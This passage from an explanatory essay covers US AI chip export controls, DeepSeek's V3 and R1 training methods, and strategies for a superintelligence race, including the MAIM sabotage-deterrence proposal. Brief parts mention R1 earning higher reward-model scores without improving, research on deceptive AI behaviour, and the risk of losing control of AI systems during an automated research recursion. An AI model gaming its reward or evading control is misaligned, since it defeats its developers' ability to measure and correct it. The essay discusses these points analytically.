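MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works with. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, and a chip that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from getting a higher TPP just because it works with shorter numbers, which are easier to process.

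Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI when the rule came out, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made two chips for Chinese customers that were legal to export. The A800 had the same processing speed as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 had the same processing speed as the newer H100, but its links were cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

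Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results, so slower links leave them waiting part of the time. But good programming can hide some of the delay, and DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips the first rule didn't cover could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI.

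The first rule may therefore have reduced China's compute much less than officials intended. They had refused to give industry a longer warning because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But because of the gap in the chip test, the same buyers then had about a year to order A800s and H800s.

### How the second rule closed the gap

The second rule, published in October 2023, dropped the test of link speed. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence however slow its links were, which caught both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia could no longer fix the problem by slowing the links, but it might have sold more chips of lower power instead. Officials therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only parts made with modern transistor designs count towards the area.)

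| TPP of a data-centre chip | Performance density | Rule for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, during which officials could object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, during which officials could object |

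A chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a licence if its area is 300 square millimetres, because its density is then 6.7. If its area is 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and anyone may export it without a licence. The smaller chip is a modern one that a buyer could combine in large numbers to replace a banned chip. The larger one is probably an older design that would use much more electricity for the same work.

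CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 100 chips against the new test and found that it also covered some powerful gaming chips. Officials extended the controls to 43 more countries because Chinese companies had been buying through third countries. They also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider, and CSET expected that gap to be one of the next things regulators looked at.

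Some companies objected that the controls would hurt American business and help its rivals. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern and had tried to keep the controls narrow. CSET also expected the rule to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. It expected them to rely on stockpiles and weaker chips in the short term, but left open how much any of this would slow China's military use of AI.

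### Aschenbrenner joins the two arguments

Leopold Aschenbrenner defended the compute barrier by pointing to superintelligence, whereas government officials had pointed to weapons. He worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and soon started an investment fund based on the same view of the future. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued roughly as follows.

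1. If compute, spending and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any job that people do remotely, is plausible by 2027.
2. AGI will then do AI research, and superintelligence will follow about a year later.
3. Superintelligence will speed up all of science and technology, giving its owner a decisive military advantage.
4. Building it will take enormous data centres and perhaps tens of per cent more electricity than the United States now produces. American natural gas could supply this.
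5. China can still compete, by building data centres of its own or by stealing algorithms and model weights that American companies barely protect.
6. If China gets there first, it may establish a totalitarian order that nobody can overturn. The United States must therefore secure its laboratories and keep a healthy lead.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (chapter summary reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

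In this argument, compute both brings superintelligence closer and keeps China behind. The fifth step shows how easily the second effect could fail. A thief who copies a model's trained weights gets the result of all the compute used to train it, without building a data centre. This is why Aschenbrenner cared about security as much as chips, and why export controls alone could not protect the lead he wanted.

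The third step depends on how much advantage a short lead gives. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* summarises Aschenbrenner as claiming that superintelligence could fit 100 years of discoveries into a decade, and that even a lead of months could be overwhelming. But at that pace a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, far short of Kokotajlo's rough standard of 30 years. Months would be enough only if progress were much faster at the start of the decade than on average, or if one early discovery, such as a way to disable nuclear forces, decided the outcome.

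Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it would give the leader time for safety. He thought controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable problem, and a fast intelligence explosion would make mistakes easy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger gap lets the leader take more care. But Aschenbrenner also wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In the model, that view would put enmity close to its maximum, which works against the benefit of a larger gap.

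Not everyone accepted the first step either. The reviewer in The New Atlantis (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*) found the essay convincingly written but thought it quite possible that Aschenbrenner was wrong. Christiano's slow-takeoff objection applies to the second and third steps, because China would have its own slightly weaker AI by then and would not face superintelligence with only the weapons of 2024.

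In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judged that Aschenbrenner's forecasts had held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected, and research on deceptive behaviour in AI models weakened his optimism about safety.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its most ambitious chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy hardly any. Most other countries were each limited to chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, unless the buyers had special approval. American cloud companies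 with this approval could build more abroad but had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

The rule also covered models themselves for the first time. A company needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, though open-weight models were exempt.

Officials assumed that compute was a good measure of what a model could do, that the most capable models would keep needing tens of thousands of chips, that American companies would remain the main suppliers, and that other countries would accept limits instead of turning to China. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, so nobody knows whether the last assumption was right.

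The first assumption looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 fell below the limit of 10²⁶ operations, while Grok 4, a weaker model, used about five times the limit. If compute alone determined how far Chinese models lag, the fourteen-to-one US advantage in chips would put them about two years behind, assuming the growth rate seen in image recognition. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. National stocks of chips are only a rough guide to what one developer uses, but the error would have to be large to explain a difference of 17 months.

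## DeepSeek and what efficient training changes, January 2025

DeepSeek, a small Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, seemed to disprove the assumption that a company needs a large supply of advanced chips to build a leading model. The American chip controls were based on that assumption. In December 2024, DeepSeek released a language model called V3 and reported that its training had cost only $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering, which performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. DeepSeek published the weights of both models and explained in detail how it had trained them.

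### How V3 saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its layers contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores 256 of them and sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores. A shared expert also processes every token.

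V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters in use, the 6*ND* rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate. A model that used all 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations. This comparison overstates the saving somewhat, because that model would probably have been better.

This design predates DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to Google's translation system GShard in 2020 and to Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Mixtral used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time, or more than one in four. V3 uses a much smaller share, about one in 18.

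A router tends to send too many tokens to a few popular experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number *bᵢ* to each expert's score *sᵢ* and had the router pick the eight experts with the highest *sᵢ* + *bᵢ*. After every training step, *bᵢ* goes down a little if expert *i* received too many tokens and up if it received too few. The router uses *bᵢ* only to choose experts and weights their outputs using *sᵢ* alone, so balancing the load interferes less with what the model learns.

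V3 also needs less memory to run. To write the next token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones, and it normally stores two long lists of numbers (keys and values) for each of them. V3 stores a much shorter list,

*c* = *Wh*

where *h* is the model's internal description of a token and *W* is a trained matrix that compresses it. Other trained matrices rebuild the keys and values from *c* when the model needs them. (A small extra part, which records the token's position, stays uncompressed.) The same chip can then handle longer texts or more users, so this mostly makes the model cheaper to serve.

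DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a small range of values, so one unusually large number can force all the others to be rounded too coarsely. DeepSeek divided the numbers into blocks and scaled each block separately, so that a large number affects the rounding only in its own block. Nvidia's H800 chips also lost accuracy when adding up many 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its level in 16-bit training.

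The American rules did not account for this saving, because a chip's total processing performance stays the same when the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A developer that learned to train with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as much work from a legal chip.

The last group of savings came from working around the H800's slow links. V3's experts sat on different chips, so tokens had to travel between them, and DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as computation. A chip that did one and then the other would spend about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which each chip computes on one batch of data while it exchanges another, which removes nearly all of the waiting. The 2,048 chips were in groups of eight, with links inside a group about 3.2 times as fast as links between groups. DeepSeek limited each token to four groups,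 sent it once to each of those groups over the slow links, and passed it on to its experts over the fast ones.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first built an experimental model called R1-Zero by giving V3 problems whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, for example 1 if the final number in a maths problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the program runs a set of tests.
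3. Each answer gets an advantage *A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the average reward of the 16 answers and *s* their standard deviation.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no answer is better than the rest and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but not hopeless. (There was also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the correct format, which this example leaves out.)

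The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will get. DeepSeek instead used the average reward for a group of answers, so it didn't need the second model.

R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of good reasoning during this training. It began writing much longer answers and checking its own work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

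R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered general conversation.

| Test | V3 | OpenAI o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
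| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

These figures are DeepSeek's, except for the o1 scores, which it took from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and software but was well behind in factual recall. Training R1 to reason seems to have improved its skills far more than its knowledge.

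This training works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. For tasks such as writing, it had to use another model to score the answers. It did this only in the last 400 steps, because R1 began to get higher scores without getting better. The method also needs a strong model to start from. R1 started from V3, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also distilled its models deliberately.

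### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its famous figure by multiplying hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
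| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are plausible, because 2,048 chips would complete the whole programme in about 57 days. Training R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, bringing the total for both models to about $5.87 million.

But this is what it would cost to repeat the final training, already knowing which methods work. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It had first tested its ideas for R1 on a smaller model, using Nvidia A100s, and the $294,000 doesn't appear to include those tests. V3's last training stage also used examples from an early R1-series model, which DeepSeek had to build first. Neither total covers salaries, buying chips or serving users.

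The company's whole investment was far larger. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres. Allen also quotes an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the famous figure. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources. If it was right that DeepSeek had 50,000 recent Nvidia chips, training V3 used 4% of them for two months.

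The same problem affects comparisons with American models. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million, which would make V3 about 18 times cheaper. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took only about six times as much compute as V3. The remaining factor of three must come from cheaper chips or from differences in what each figure includes.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of lying about its chips, since admitting it had used banned H100s would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. Allen thought DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 on H800s was credible, because so much of the model's engineering makes sense only on chips with slow links between them. That doesn't rule out DeepSeek having H100s as well, and SemiAnalysis claimed it had at least 10,000.

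### The market shock and the first reading of it

V3's cost had been public for a month before investors reacted. On 27 January, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded on Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a loss Allen puts at more than $600 billion. Investors feared that developers who could train good models with fewer chips would buy fewer.

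Using less compute per task doesn't necessarily reduce total demand for compute. If each task needs a third of the compute but people run five times as many tasks, total demand rises by two-thirds. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the man who saw it in Britain's use of coal. Evidence from the next few weeks suggested that demand was rising. Rental prices for H100s on Amazon's cloud rose, the four largest American buyers announced nearly 50% more spending on chips and data centres for 2025, and Nvidia's shares recovered most of their loss.

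The political argument lasted longer. Tobias Feakin gave one view of it in *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom Allen quotes, added the claim that the controls had backfired.

1. American strategy assumed that leading models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China could not get.
2. DeepSeek built a model near the frontier with fewer and weaker chips.
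3. Leading AI therefore no longer depends so heavily on the best hardware, and controlling that hardware gives Washington less power.
4. The controls made matters worse for the United States, because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.
5. Poorer countries will choose low-cost Chinese AI, which will give Beijing influence over standards, finance and trade.

R1's price was 4% of o1's, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, though they warn that DeepSeek may have been making very little profit. Much of V3's communication software would have been less useful without the limits on the H800, and this partly supports the fourth step.

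The third step is harder to defend. Feakin recommends that the United States consider extending its controls to weaker chips, which would achieve little if chips no longer mattered. His evidence fits the more modest claim that good models now need fewer of the best chips and that controls have to cover more kinds of chip to have the same effect.

Yasir Atalan took a position between the two sides in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He agreed that controls could not stop innovation and wanted narrower ones. But he rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American chips.

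### The case that the controls still mattered

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion within days. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". Amodei was not neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He also knew the subject well. The programmer Simon Willison points out in a blog post, also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that Amodei was one of the people behind the 2020 scaling laws.

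Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's main point was that new methods constantly make training cheaper, so later models should cost less. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his judgment that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older", for much less money. Lin and Heim agree, writing that over 12 years better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months.

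GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, matching GPT-4 should have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations when V3 came out 21 months later, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for V3. A model only as good as GPT-4 would therefore have been on the trend with that much compute. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by enough to suggest that the old relation between compute and capability no longer held. There was also a precedent in 2022, when a company called Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the $4.6 million it had cost two years before.

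Allen thought the surprising part was that the advance came from China, and from a team educated almost entirely there. He also insisted the advance was real. American researchers had already reproduced some of the results. American companies had privately discovered some of the methods earlier, but others were new.

DeepSeek received its A100s before any export controls took effect, and it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In roughly the year before that cutoff, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about the first rule, which failed to cover the H800, and provides little evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it.

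Lin and Heim argue that an earlier ban on the H800 would have forced DeepSeek to use the H20, a chip with 6.7 times less processing power. On that basis, training V3 would have taken about 13,700 chips for two months, or the number DeepSeek actually used for just over a year. This would have been a serious obstacle but perhaps not a decisive one, since SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s.

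Both reports also dispute the claim that the controls backfired. Every leading AI company was already trying to improve efficiency to save money, and High-Flyer had worked on fast computing before the controls existed. Lin and Heim add that if scarcity helped research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Allen asks how far China might have got without the controls, and notes that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip kept from China went to someone else, usually an American buyer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

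Mixture of experts, compressed memory and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had good reasons to use them even with 50,000 H100s. Scarcity may still have influenced what DeepSeek chose to work on, but the export controls probably changed the direction of its research more than they sped it up.

### What leaders and followers each gain

The strongest point in this second reading is that American companies could use DeepSeek's methods too. Heim had set out the reasoning in 2023, in a model he developed with Pilz and other colleagues. In that model, more efficient training helps followers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and also moves the leader further ahead (the performance effect).

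They illustrate it with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has moved far beyond X, so it no longer leads on that capability but has had the best model throughout.

The lag formula, ln *R* / ln *g*, shows how much the two effects matter. Here *R* is the ratio of the two sides' effective compute, not just their budgets. The earlier example used *g* = 3.6 and held budgets fixed, but developers also spend more each year. Allen cites Epoch AI's estimates that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms and designs added another factor of three. Rounding the first number up to five gives *g* = 15. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective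 compute is then ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about 10 months.

| Change from the starting case | *R* | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| The follower alone finds a method three times as efficient | 3.3 | 5 |
| Both use the new method | 10 | 10 |
| The leader alone finds the new method | 30 | 15 |
| Chip controls halve the follower's compute | 20 | 13 |

In the third row, both sides adopt the new method and their effective compute triples, so the follower still needs 10 months to reach the leader's new level. It needs only 5 months, instead of 10, to reach the level the leader had the day before. This is the access effect, and it can be mistaken for a narrowing gap. Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from comparing DeepSeek with models that American companies had released before applying its methods to their larger stocks of chips.

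DeepSeek published nearly everything, so its advantage was bound to be short-lived. American developers publish much less. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrecy to concentrate new methods in the leading companies, with others getting them only through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery. If so, a follower that publishes its improvements while the leader hides its own will tend to fall further behind, unless it can learn enough from the leader's models to compensate.

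The formula also explains most of the difference between the lag implied by the national chip figures and the measured lag. With a fourteen-to-one American advantage and growth of 3.6-fold a year, China should have been two years behind, but Epoch AI measured an average of seven months. With 15-fold growth, the expected lag is just under 12 months. A seven-month lag would then mean that the leading American developers had about five times the effective compute of their Chinese rivals. Better Chinese methods, distillation, or the use of American chips for other work could each explain why the ratio is five rather than fourteen.

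This assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, which export controls aim to prevent. Suppose Chinese developers could increase their compute only threefold a year while American ones managed fivefold, with both sharing better methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would start about 13 months behind. Two years later it would have one twenty-eighth of the leader's and be 18 months behind. This is why Allen expected most of the effect of the controls to come later, and why V3 was not enough to tell whether they worked.

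Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first and smaller ones soon after. The lag between them is also the time available to prepare. A company whose model can break into power stations could use it to find and repair the weak points before others have the same capability. A lag of 5 months instead of 10 halves that time, and in some fields, such as biological weapons, a better model may not help the defender much anyway.

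### How fast methods are improving

Every result in the table depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers do not know well. Lin and Heim's halving time of eight months equals a factor of 2.8 a year, close to Epoch AI's older estimate of three. In December 2025 Epoch AI suggested a factor of about six, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which it becomes cheaper to match a capability that a model has already shown.

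If compute still grows fivefold a year and the follower still has a tenth of the leader's, the lags are as follows.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 3 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025, low end | 1 | 17 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025, high end | 50 | 5 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 | 5 to 6 |

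The lag depends on the logarithms of the estimates, so it changes much less than they do. Raising the factor from 3 to 60 only halves the lag.

The MIRI figures need care because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is possible and can train on data produced by better models. The leader has no better model to learn from, so its own methods may improve more slowly than catch-up rates suggest. In that case, the two sides would not grow at the same rate, and the real lag would be shorter than the table shows.

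A new method may also bring larger gains to a developer with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this was true of the most important change of the past decade, the move to the transformer design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the previous design grew with the size of the training run. Suppose the same new method makes the follower three times as efficient but the leader, with ten times the compute, four times as efficient. *R* rises from 10 to 13.3 and the lag from 10 months to nearly 12. More efficient methods would then help the leader stay ahead, and estimates based on the largest models would exaggerate how fast small developers were improving.

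### Why compute still matters

AI companies use chips for experiments as well as for training finished models. Lin and Heim compare developing a model to chemistry, where a researcher tries many mixtures and throws most of them away. A company with ten times the compute can try ten times as many. V3 depended on such experiments, including trials of 8-bit training that each ran for about a trillion tokens. Finding better algorithms therefore depends partly on compute, and a company short of chips may find fewer, however well it uses the chips it has.

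Reasoning models need still more compute. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had to generate those 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. R1 also writes out its reasoning every time somebody uses it. In DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples, mathematics answers averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for answers to general questions. Lin and Heim regarded this as a new scaling law, in which a model performs better when it uses more compute on each answer.

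Serving a model can take more compute than training it. A model that uses *N* parameters for each token needs about 2*N* operations to process a token for a user and 6*N* to learn from one, so the compute that trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens could process about 44 trillion for users. Chinese models handled 61 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in one week of September 2026. Even if they had all used as little compute per token as V3, that week's work would have taken more compute than training V3 did.

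Within days of its success, DeepSeek's service was failing repeatedly, and the company stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a chip shortage was far more likely. Even OpenAI, which was then serving 400 million people a week, had to limit use of its new model, GPT-4.5, because it had too few chips. Atalan expected a chip shortage to stop China from offering its AI services worldwide.

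The United States could limit how many people DeepSeek served, but it had much less control over how many used DeepSeek's models, because the weights were open. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can download R1 and run it on American chips in its own data centre, without using any of China's chips.

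## Strategies for a race to superintelligence and the case against racing, 2025 and 2026

Six months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration published a plan for staying ahead. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, opens with a statement in which Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. His adviser David Sacks said the United States has to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). According to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the plan contains more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen American diplomacy and security. The White House promised that winning would bring human flourishing,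 economic competitiveness and national security.

None of these aims requires superintelligence. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the goal as AI supremacy in the race with China, but a country could be supreme in ordinary AI, as Britain once was in steam engines. That kind of race has no end, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish this policy of keeping a general technological advantage from a race to build superintelligence. They thought that keeping a general advantage was still the dominant view in Washington, although a congressional commission had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

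In a general competition, the country that uses AI most widely may gain more than the one that invents it. Low-cost Chinese models are therefore a direct threat to the Action Plan, under which the Commerce and State departments work with industry to export American AI. By the autumn of 2026, developers on OpenRouter were sending more work to Chinese models than to American ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Loosening the controls makes some sense for a country competing for markets, but very little for one that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything.

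### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would not stand by while a government built superintelligence, and that this could be made a source of stability. It calls its proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

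1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Rivals can't rely on its promise not to do so, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They will therefore see its project as a threat to their survival.
4. AI projects are easy to sabotage.
5. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect others to wreck the project, so it has a reason not to try.

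Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is easy. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the available methods, which range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort.

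Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They think this is the most likely way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and also a likely way to lose control of the AI systems.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike or even be identified. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the two countries most likely to build superintelligence have many. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that a state might still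 take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Much therefore depends on how well states can track their rivals' progress. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden breakthrough could catch a state by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because governments may act on weaker evidence if they come to regard sabotage as legitimate self-defence.

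David Abecassis of MIRI pointed out that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a limit, they would also use inspections to set earlier limits.

Other critics said that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, though nobody has tested the exact threshold. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a power grid failure is obvious, while a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably visible already. A rival would have to judge from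 outside the laboratory when the company had handed over too much.

The most awkward objection came from Rehman and colleagues, who argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would use up money and effort that could have gone into research, and that a state that refused all demands for openness would reveal its intentions. Both disadvantages are real, but whether they are enough to deter a state depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed and what the state receives in return for stopping.

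MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect theirs in ways that others might see as a serious escalation. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to secure American laboratories. If Chinese agents can sabotage a laboratory, they can probably also steal from it. But if companies improve their security, physical attacks may be the only way left to sabotage their projects. *Against racing to AGI* describes a regime based only on threatened missile strikes as dangerously unstable.

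### What cheap training does to deterrence

Efficient training weakens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because smaller projects are harder for rivals to find and sabotage. Suppose the first superintelligence took 100,000 chips to train, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. Four years later, training an equivalent system would take about 1,200 chips, fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. A government could put those chips in an ordinary data centre, or keep copies of the project in several places.

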